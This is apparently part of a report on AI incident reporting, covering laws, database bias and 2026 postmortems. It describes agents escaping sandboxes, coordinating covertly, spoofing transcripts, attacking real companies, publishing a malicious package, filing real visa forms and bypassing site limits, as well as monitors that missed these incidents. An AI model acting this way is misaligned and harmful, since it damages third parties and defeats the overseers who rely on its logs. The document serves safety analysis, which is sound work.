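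All 307 incidents were already public, so the study can't show how many AI failures the press never covers. Researchers could get closer to that number by first searching filings for AI failures and then checking how many are missing from AIID.

### Who has to report what

A legal duty can make a company report incidents it would rather keep quiet, but only those the law defines as reportable. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no US federal law specifically targets developers of highly capable AI or broadly requires them to make dangerous model behaviour public. The European Union, California and New York impose narrower duties. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main definitions and deadlines in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and note that New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The Paypers' *New York RAISE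 Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline and starting date, and confirms that California's law has been in force since January 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
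| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, as the Act defines them | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours |

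The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have occurred, so it excludes near misses. Suppose an AI system controls a city's water treatment and sometimes orders ten times too much chlorine. Operators catch 99 of every 100 such errors, but the one they miss makes people seriously ill. The company has to report only the error they missed. Another city that studied such reports would never read about a check that worked, and might wrongly conclude that human checks are useless.

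Three of the four incident categories in California's law require harm. The first covers death or bodily injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the second covers death or bodily injury after loss of control of a model, and the third covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This can count as an incident before anyone gets hurt, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

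These conditions exclude some of the most instructive cases. In the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of an outside project, not its own developer, and nobody was injured, so the case would probably not be reportable in California. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials also said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable under EU law but says future incidents may not be.

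In October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called the process "not optional". Their statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reproduce in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, doesn't define an incident or specify a penalty. They were responding to an incident that Anthropic had reported to the government, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

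Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting the following week. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government. As of October, then, the demand was broader than any of the laws in the table but relied on companies' cooperation. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a company that sells AI software, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If agencies do so, companies would have one less reason to stay silent, though they might still face private lawsuits.

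The US standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have gone furthest in including near misses, though their guidance is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, counts an event as a "control incident" if an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines human oversight or the limits its operator has set. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider. Near misses are a separate category, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, although they would probably not be reportable in California.

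### Equal harm, unequal reporting

Differences in reporting can make equally safe systems look very different. As an invented example, suppose banks and online shops both use AI agents to issue refunds. Each sector handles 10 million refunds a year, and its agents make a harmful error in one of every 10,000, so each sector has 1,000 harmful errors a year. Banks must report errors to a regulator, and 60 per cent of their errors (600) end up in a public database. Shops deal mostly with customer complaints, and only 3 per cent of their errors (30) reach the database.

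Suppose that agents at banks and shops make harmful errors equally often, but the database gains 600 records about banks and 30 about shops. Banks then look 20 times as dangerous. If every bank has a person approve each refund and no shop does, about 95 per cent of the recorded errors come from agents that needed approval. A reader who trusted the database might therefore remove the approval step.

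Anyone who knew the reporting rates could correct the counts by dividing 600 by 0.6 and 30 by 0.03, which gives 1,000 in both cases, but nobody knows the rates. Kumar and colleagues point out that even finding the same event in several sources doesn't reveal how many events never became public, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random.

Selection bias matters much less when the lesson is only that a certain mechanism exists. Suppose one of the 30 shop records shows in detail that an agent paid a customer twice because its connection dropped after the first payment. That is enough for a bank to check whether its own agent could do the same, however many similar cases the database has missed. Selection bias can hide other mechanisms, but it doesn't cast doubt on this one. The report could still be false, so the reader needs to judge the evidence for that one case.

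Unreported incidents make lessons about how common a failure is, whether it is increasing, or which sector is worse less reliable, because those lessons depend on the missing cases. The same is true of the lesson that a safeguard works, because when a safeguard prevents harm unnoticed, nobody has anything to report.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry shows how strongly a collection can be shaped by how events become public. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the registry has no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

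Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. Such a company benefits from alarming figures, but to their credit, the researchers devote much of their paper to warning readers not to treat the figures as estimates of risk. Readers can check a label against its source more easily than they can check whether commercial interests influenced where the researchers looked. A correction process independent of the employer was not yet operating when the researchers closed the catalogue.

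The registry distinguishes between harm that somebody suffered and harm that a researcher showed to be possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. One paper's title calls this a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

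Across the whole registry, 184 of 487 records (38 per cent) involve real harm. The share depends almost entirely on how the event came to light:

| How the event became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

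Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24 per cent. A single website about security research supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. The share can therefore change depending on who publishes reports, even if the agents behave the same way.

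The same problem explains most of the registry's most tempting pattern, in which harm appears to rise with autonomy. The counts for the core group show how closely the share of records with real harm follows the share that describe attacks in real use or failures with no attacker:

| Autonomy of the system | Records | Attacks in real use or failures with no attacker | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
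| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Needs a person's approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all four cases involving assistants and in 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if each level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. This removed most of the gap, giving shares of 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent in the order of the table.

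That recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because the approval group's two attacks and accidental failures are far too few for a reliable adjustment. There may be so few because approval prevents most harm and its successes go unreported, or because few companies used agents with an approval step. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind were running and how much work they did.

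### Safeguards and permissions that nobody recorded

Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to capture how agents fail, including the tools an agent could use and the safeguards around it. But the sources for 390 of the 487 records, or 80 per cent, don't establish what happened to the safeguards. None of the 487 records includes the agent's level of access to its tools. The records also contain too little information to analyse how much authority an agent had, whether its action was reversible or how much money the action cost.

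These are some of the facts a second company would need most. The broader lesson of the Replit deletion was to use permissions to block actions that are hard to undo, and an engineer can't apply it to another case without knowing what the agent had permission to do. A missing safeguard label is also easy to misread. If a news story doesn't mention a confirmation prompt, there may have been no prompt, or there may have been one that somebody clicked through. The fix is to add a prompt in the first case and to improve it in the second. Kumar and colleagues therefore record an unmentioned safeguard as "unknown", not as "none".

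Incident reports sometimes leave out facts because the company keeps them private, and sometimes because nobody kept a record of them. A reporting duty imposed later cannot recover lost records. Sidhu and colleagues note that investigators need technical context, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and organisational context, such as who could approve what. But current memory systems for AI agents may not keep enough records for an investigation, and logging more of what users type can threaten their privacy.

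LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A company could therefore report on time and still leave other companies unable to learn why the incident happened. NIST, NSA and CISA do ask for evidence in their guidance, and Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis among the guidance's recommendations, but following it is voluntary.

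### Failures with no attacker

Test designers can still learn from incomplete records what they have overlooked. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for AI agents. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with each of 62 attacks. All test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

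Kumar and colleagues match these cases to only three of the registry's 12 types of product or component: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every case also requires an attacker, but the registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of which caused real harm. In some of these failures, agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to publish. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database, as Replit's agent did with no attacker involved.

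This comparison covers only one benchmark, InjecAgent, and doesn't fault it, because its developers built it to test one kind of attack. AISI's 100 simulated scenarios test what agents do without an attacker's prompting, but only in hacking exercises. The 87 harmful cases show that agents cause harm by accident, which is reason enough to test for such accidents. Although these cases make up nearly half of the registry's records of real harm, they don't establish that accidents cause half of the harm from agents in general.

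Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and its means of recovery, without adding any malicious text. For example, an engineer could give a coding agent a half-finished database update and permission to delete tables, then interrupt its connection and see what it does.

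## What happened after AI postmortems were published

Even an incomplete report can be useful, because it can prompt other organisations to check their own systems. The clearest example so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Publicity has achieved much less in the courts, where people have kept citing AI-invented cases for years after the first such mistake became world news.

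### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a "zero-day", a previously unknown software flaw, and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to the blog post *Look at Them, Dancing*, OpenAI learned of the attack roughly a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already published a long account of it.

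METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to investigate at OpenAI. The chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research joined them, and they worked there for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a message board OpenAI had not approved. Redwood Research's copy of the report gives the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July.

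noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the main figures. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have wanted to understand how ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, calculated its scores.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were "spoofed". A transcript is the running record of an agent's reasoning, commands and results, and is usually the first thing an investigator reads. A company searching its own transcripts for similar behaviour should therefore check them against other evidence, such as network logs, which may be harder for an agent to falsify.

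### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same sequence of events. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, Claude had broken into an outside organisation's real systems during a capture-the-flag exercise.

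The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's report, the incidents would probably have stayed hidden longer.

Routine checks had little chance of finding the three incidents. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random 1 per cent of its runs, it has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of six such runs (1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>). OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search all the transcripts and an idea of what to look for.

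OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. Anthropic had searched for any case in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. A search for OpenAI's exact mechanism would have missed all three incidents. That description is close to what Pawson and Tilley mean by middle range, since it is specific enough to look for and general enough to include a different technical cause.

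The AI agent that Anthropic used for that search overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set.

| Model | How it came to attack a real target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
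| Opus 4.7 | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | A fictional company's instructions named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application |

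Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

### What else changed, and where

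OpenAI's disclosure also changed Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits the disclosure with showing that Anthropic should strengthen the sandbox itself, the isolated environment in which a test runs. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and expanded its existing use of its own models to look for ways out of the sandbox. It also built simulations that draw on the Hugging Face attack.

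This is better evidence of transfer than the search, because none of Anthropic's four incidents involved breaking out of a sandbox, so the company was protecting itself against a failure it knew about only from somebody else. But we can't tell whether the change has prevented any harm. When Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, so there was no earlier rate of escapes to reduce.

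The disclosure didn't prevent the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which AISI dates to 25 to 28 July, within a week of OpenAI's announcement. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a warning about leaks from sealed environments may not have seemed relevant. Its staff noticed the problem quickly, raising a security alert about 12 hours after the exercise finished, according to *Look at Them, Dancing*.

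Organisations that might have been victims also investigated. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents, including edits to its wikis, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Wikimedia and Anthropic have almost nothing in common, but both could use the same report to check their own logs. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to Axios reporting that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*.

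### Several incidents with one supplier

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one partner, Irregular, whose work includes creating simulated networks for models to attack. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular also tests models for OpenAI and Meta. *Look at Them, Dancing* names Irregular as the contractor in a case at each company. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, running in a misconfigured test environment, had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Hexnode, a software vendor, describes that case, which is very similar to the Opus 4.7 incident.

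These incidents provide several pieces of evidence about how models behave when they reach the real internet, but may provide only one about how the connection came to be open. Two laboratories that buy from the same supplier can suffer the same fault without making the mistake independently. The lesson "check Irregular's networks" therefore applies almost perfectly to Irregular's other customers, while a laboratory with a different supplier learns only that such a misunderstanding is possible.

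Anthropic also found that models had used configuration errors in its own sandboxes, although none led to a break-in outside. Similar mistakes can therefore happen without Irregular's involvement, but this finding doesn't establish how common they are at other companies.

A shared supplier also offers a direct way to spread a remedy. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

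- Run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation begins.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline.
- State which targets and actions are in scope, and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
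- Monitor the agent while it works, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

The rule about wording would have helped with Claude's prompts, which contained a false claim and no instruction. A supplier might never search an incident database, but it has a strong commercial reason to read its customer's conditions. These conditions, however, apply only when Anthropic's partners run evaluations related to cybersecurity.

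### A first explanation that didn't last

Anthropic's July postmortem described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. According to the postmortem, Claude was wrong about where it was but otherwise did what the exercise required. The company was somewhat reassured that its research model stopped attacking once it identified the target as real in its reasoning.

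In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. When Anthropic restarted the research model from different points in its transcript, the model continued attacking in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

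The July version's remedy, cutting the environments off from the internet, remained sound even though its theory of the model's behavior was doubtful. Anthropic still believes that this would have prevented all of the incidents, whatever was going on inside the model. A developer who concluded in July that newer models could be trusted to stop by themselves would have been much worse off than one who adopted the remedy.

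The revision matters for safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which review an agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A company that copied only the second set would have missed that incident too.

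Anthropic also tested one possible cause, training that rewards cheating. It further trained an Opus-class model on 80 flawed environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The result is useful to any developer that trains models in a similar way, because it shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't prove that rewarding cheating caused the real incidents, and Anthropic's later review found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

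Publishing within days let other laboratories check their systems early, but the analysis was not yet finished. This is reasonable if readers see the correction. A database entry that summarises the first version and is never updated will preserve the weaker explanation.

### Visa forms and Epoch AI's website

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases in October. They included Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The omissions protect the organisations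 but leave other developers with less to learn from.

The 20 visa applications to the US State Department are the best known of these cases. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. Similarly, the internal research model looked for real targets when it couldn't reach its fictional one, although that was a hacking exercise, which is very different from filing a visa form.

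According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), agents submitted one visa application in May and the other 19 in August. The lesson of the July postmortem wasn't available in May. By August, Anthropic had publicly described agents that turned to real systems when they couldn't reach the intended ones, but the same thing was happening in another part of its own testing.

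Anthropic's advice to confirm that a task is solvable would have fitted this case almost exactly, since following it would have meant checking that the practice form loaded. But Anthropic published the advice on August 31 for cybersecurity evaluations, and it seems not to have been applied to this other kind of test in time, even within the same company. The search of 481 million transcripts may not have helped either, because Anthropic reported its results in terms of cases at least as severe as the four break-ins. An incomplete visa application that nobody processes is far less severe, even if the mechanism is much the same.

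Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. This broader restriction would have prevented all 20 applications even if nobody had thought about forms, but it makes some tests less realistic.

Another test reached the real website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, which was running an alignment evaluation. Agents probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch staff, but did not access any private data.

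By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts of agents attacking real systems during tests, and Anthropic's advice on isolation had been public for at least a month. Blocking access to Epoch's real site would have stopped the agents from probing it, so a shortage of published warnings probably doesn't explain what happened. More plausibly, people who run alignment evaluations didn't think advice about cybersecurity evaluations applied to them, or they needed some internet access and had no finer way to limit it. The first problem calls for wider guidance and the second for better tools.

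Models from other developers have shown related behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI agents, keeps a list called *Incident Investigations*, which includes a volunteer's report on MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. During runs of public benchmarks, these models tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental agency, and to get past bot checks. The report did not establish that any of them got past the checks. If the report is right, models from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and their shared supplier also tend to work around obstacles on real sites, so a developer with no incident of its own still has reason to test for this.

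### Invented court cases

Newspapers around the world covered Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case that involved one of the most widely publicised AI failures. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury, and the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

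The lesson is simple: to look up every case before citing it. This takes only a few minutes and doesn't depend on the model, the country or the area of law, so the lesson should transfer much better than those of most incident reports.

Yet the failure has continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held more than 700 decisions from many countries and was growing by several a day.

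That growth could have happened without lawyers becoming more careless. The count can rise because more people use AI to write court documents, even if each document has become less likely to contain an invented case. Judges and opposing lawyers look harder for invented cases now that they know about them, which also raises the count. Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because courts don't record how many filings involved AI.

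Researchers could get closer to a rate by drawing a random sample of filings from each year and looking up every citation, because the result wouldn't depend on whether a judge had noticed a problem. They would still have to estimate how many of the filings involved AI, perhaps through an anonymous survey of the people who wrote them.

The count does show that publicity hasn't been enough to stop the failure. Many of the people in the database represented themselves, and some of them may never have heard of Mata v. Avianca. Lawyers are much more likely to have heard of it, but they have to remember its lesson for every filing, even when a deadline is close. Anthropic could act on OpenAI's report by having a few engineers change a few systems, whereas in the courts hundreds of thousands of people each have to change a habit.

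Software that looks up each citation before a court accepts the document would be a more dependable remedy. It would work for people who had never heard of the problem, but it would not catch a real case cited for something the judge never decided.

### Postmortems from ordinary products

Most failures of AI products never become news, but engineers write them up and fix them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 such reports about systems with two or more interacting AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They included only incidents with a documented root cause. They coded the incidents separately and reached an agreement of 0.84 (kappa) after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

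They sorted the failures by where they began:

| Origin | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 25% | The document index falls out of step with the search queries |
| Generation of text | 21% | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 19% | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration, which coordinates the parts | 19% | The system retries a failed step endlessly |
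| Integration | 16% | Two components interpret the same data differently |

A scheduled job at one company rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old model to embed users' queries. The two sets of embeddings were no longer comparable, and the average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still returned documents, and the language model still wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated for nine days, until a user complained.

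Paul and Nandy call this "silent degradation" and found it in 51 per cent of the incidents. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true share may be higher, because nobody writes a postmortem for a failure they don't notice.

An analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, points to a similar weakness. Monitors missed many incidents, and people had to report 38.3 per cent of them. Companies with quite different products can therefore draw the same conclusion, that a system may give wrong answers while every technical measure is normal. They need to check the answers directly and make it easy for users to complain.

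Faults in the surrounding software recur across products too. Paul and Nandy cite an analysis of 705 user-reported failures with the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, 45.7 per cent of which came from the environment and infrastructure. In the study of 156 failures in services that run AI models, 60 per cent began in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40 per cent of those were timeouts. Timeouts also appear among Paul and Nandy's incidents. In eight of ten timeout cases, a single slow tool cut the system's output by 60 to 80 per cent.

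Lessons about faults such as timeouts should transfer better than lessons about a particular model's behaviour. A timeout can spread in the same way through a medical scribe and a shopping assistant, and replacing the model doesn't fix the problem. Software engineers also had remedies for such faults long before language models existed.

Paul and Nandy tested some of those remedies by introducing 23 kinds of fault, 100 times each, into a system with six components. A "circuit breaker", which cuts off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Quality checks on what one component passed to the next caught 73 per cent of silent failures. With three or more remedies in place, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone.

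That comparison probably overstates how well the remedies work. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they didn't compare their results with retrying failed requests after a delay, which many companies already do. They also derived the faults from the same taxonomy that guided their choice of remedies, and ran the tests on only one system. In one example, they attribute an integration failure to a number changing from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which is doubtful because standard double-precision arithmetic stores those two numbers identically.

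Another company could copy the idea of the quality check between the two components, but it would have to set the threshold from its own data. In the test system, the check blocked documents when their average similarity to the query fell below 0.62. That threshold would have caught the faulty index, whose average had dropped to 0.41. But if another company's embedding model normally gives good documents a similarity of 0.55, the same threshold would block most of its good results, and its engineers might well switch the check off.

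## Statistical studies of companies learning from others' accidents

In AI, nobody has the data to test whether one company's failure makes another company's products safer. For decades, older industries have recorded what went wrong and how much they operated. Researchers have used these records to study whether accidents at one company lead to fewer at others.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, using records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The records cover accidents and "incidents", which are less serious events, including near misses.

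| Type of airline | Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large majors | 12 | 531 | 1.18 |
| Nationals | 34 | 220 | 2.48 |
| Large regionals | 90 | 224 | 5.99 |
| Medium regionals | 174 | 371 | 8.78 |

The largest airlines had the most events but the lowest rate of events. A reader who saw only the number of events could easily conclude that these airlines were the most dangerous. AI incident databases contain counts but not rates, so they could mislead readers in the same way.

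### How researchers look for learning

Most of these studies use some version of one regression:

rate<sub>i,t</sub> = a + b × own<sub>i,t−1</sub> + c × others<sub>i,t−1</sub> + controls + error

The left-hand side is the accident rate of company i in year t. "Own" measures the company's accidents up to the year before, and "others" measures those of the rest of the industry. The controls include the company's size, age and profits. If b is negative, companies tend to have fewer accidents after having some of their own. The coefficient c estimates transfer and should be negative if companies learn from accidents elsewhere.

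However, c can be negative for reasons other than learning. Suppose an airline's competitors have 20 accidents a year, and better weather radar reduces every airline's accident rate by 0.5 per 100,000 departures each year. The running total of other airlines' accidents then rises by 20 each year while the rate falls by 0.5, so the regression gives a c of −0.025 even if no airline has learned from another's accidents.

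An analyst can add a separate term for each year, which removes anything that affected all airlines equally. But every airline could read about almost the same accidents, so this also removes most of the information about learning from others. To measure that learning, researchers need a reason to expect that some companies learned more than others from the same failure, such as being closer to it.

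Regulation is even harder to deal with, because it may be how other companies come to apply the lesson of an accident. If a crash leads to a rule and the rule prevents the next crash, an analyst who controls for the rule will find no learning, while one who ignores it can't tell whether the rule came from the crash or would have come anyway.

### Airlines and the variety of causes

Haunschild and Sullivan were mainly interested in whether airlines learn more from accidents with varied causes. They sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories and measured variety with an index:

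H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, when the average was 4.1. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of recent events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

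One airline executive told the researchers about two accidents that happened within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace some covers after fixing an engine problem, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on departing on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. The negotiation students similarly found a shared principle by comparing two cases.

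Repetition helped only with events that had a single cause. Among these, each earlier error of a given type was associated with about 16 per cent fewer later errors of that type. There was no such effect for all events taken together. A company that has had the same AI failure three times may therefore be no better at preventing it when several causes combine.

These results concern an airline's own accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan found that learning from others differed between airlines with mixed fleets and those that flew one or a few types of aircraft. For airlines with mixed fleets, a 10 per cent rise in the total miles the industry had flown was associated with 0.27 to 0.71 fewer events per 100,000 departures, depending on the statistical model, compared with an average of 2.82 for those airlines. Airlines with more uniform fleets showed no such improvement.

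Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that regulators put more pressure on the complex airlines, which are also more likely to have departments that analyse industry data. If AI is similar, a large laboratory will get more from other companies' postmortems than a small firm with one product. But miles flown are a poor measure of other airlines' accidents because they rise every year, as technology improves and rules tighten. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that their measure includes both of these changes. Although the study is good evidence that complex airlines improved with the industry, it only weakly supports the claim that they did so by learning from others' accidents.

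### Learning that appears in random data

Some findings about learning from failure may be products of the statistical method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. They then ran a common form of the regression, which uses running totals of past successes and failures. In a data set with six failures, each failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance was only 1 per cent. They repeated this with 1,000 random data sets, and most of the estimates looked statistically significant.

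This is partly because the number of failures stays the same between one failure and the next while successes accumulate, and the run can end only with a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely with each success, and the regression offsets this with an apparent fall in risk after each failure.

Bennett and Snyder also tried a method without this flaw, which looks at the next few attempts after a failure. They applied it to liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation was associated with a higher chance of another failure.

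This casts the most doubt on *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which used running totals of this kind for orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004. Madsen and Desai concluded that organisations learn more from failures than from successes and forget the lessons of failure more slowly. They may be right, but their regression could have produced much the same result even if no learning had occurred. Bennett and Snyder also list Haunschild and Sullivan's work among the similar designs, though the problem probably affects it less because it counts only the previous three years and its main result concerns variety. Bennett and Snyder didn't rerun any of the earlier studies.

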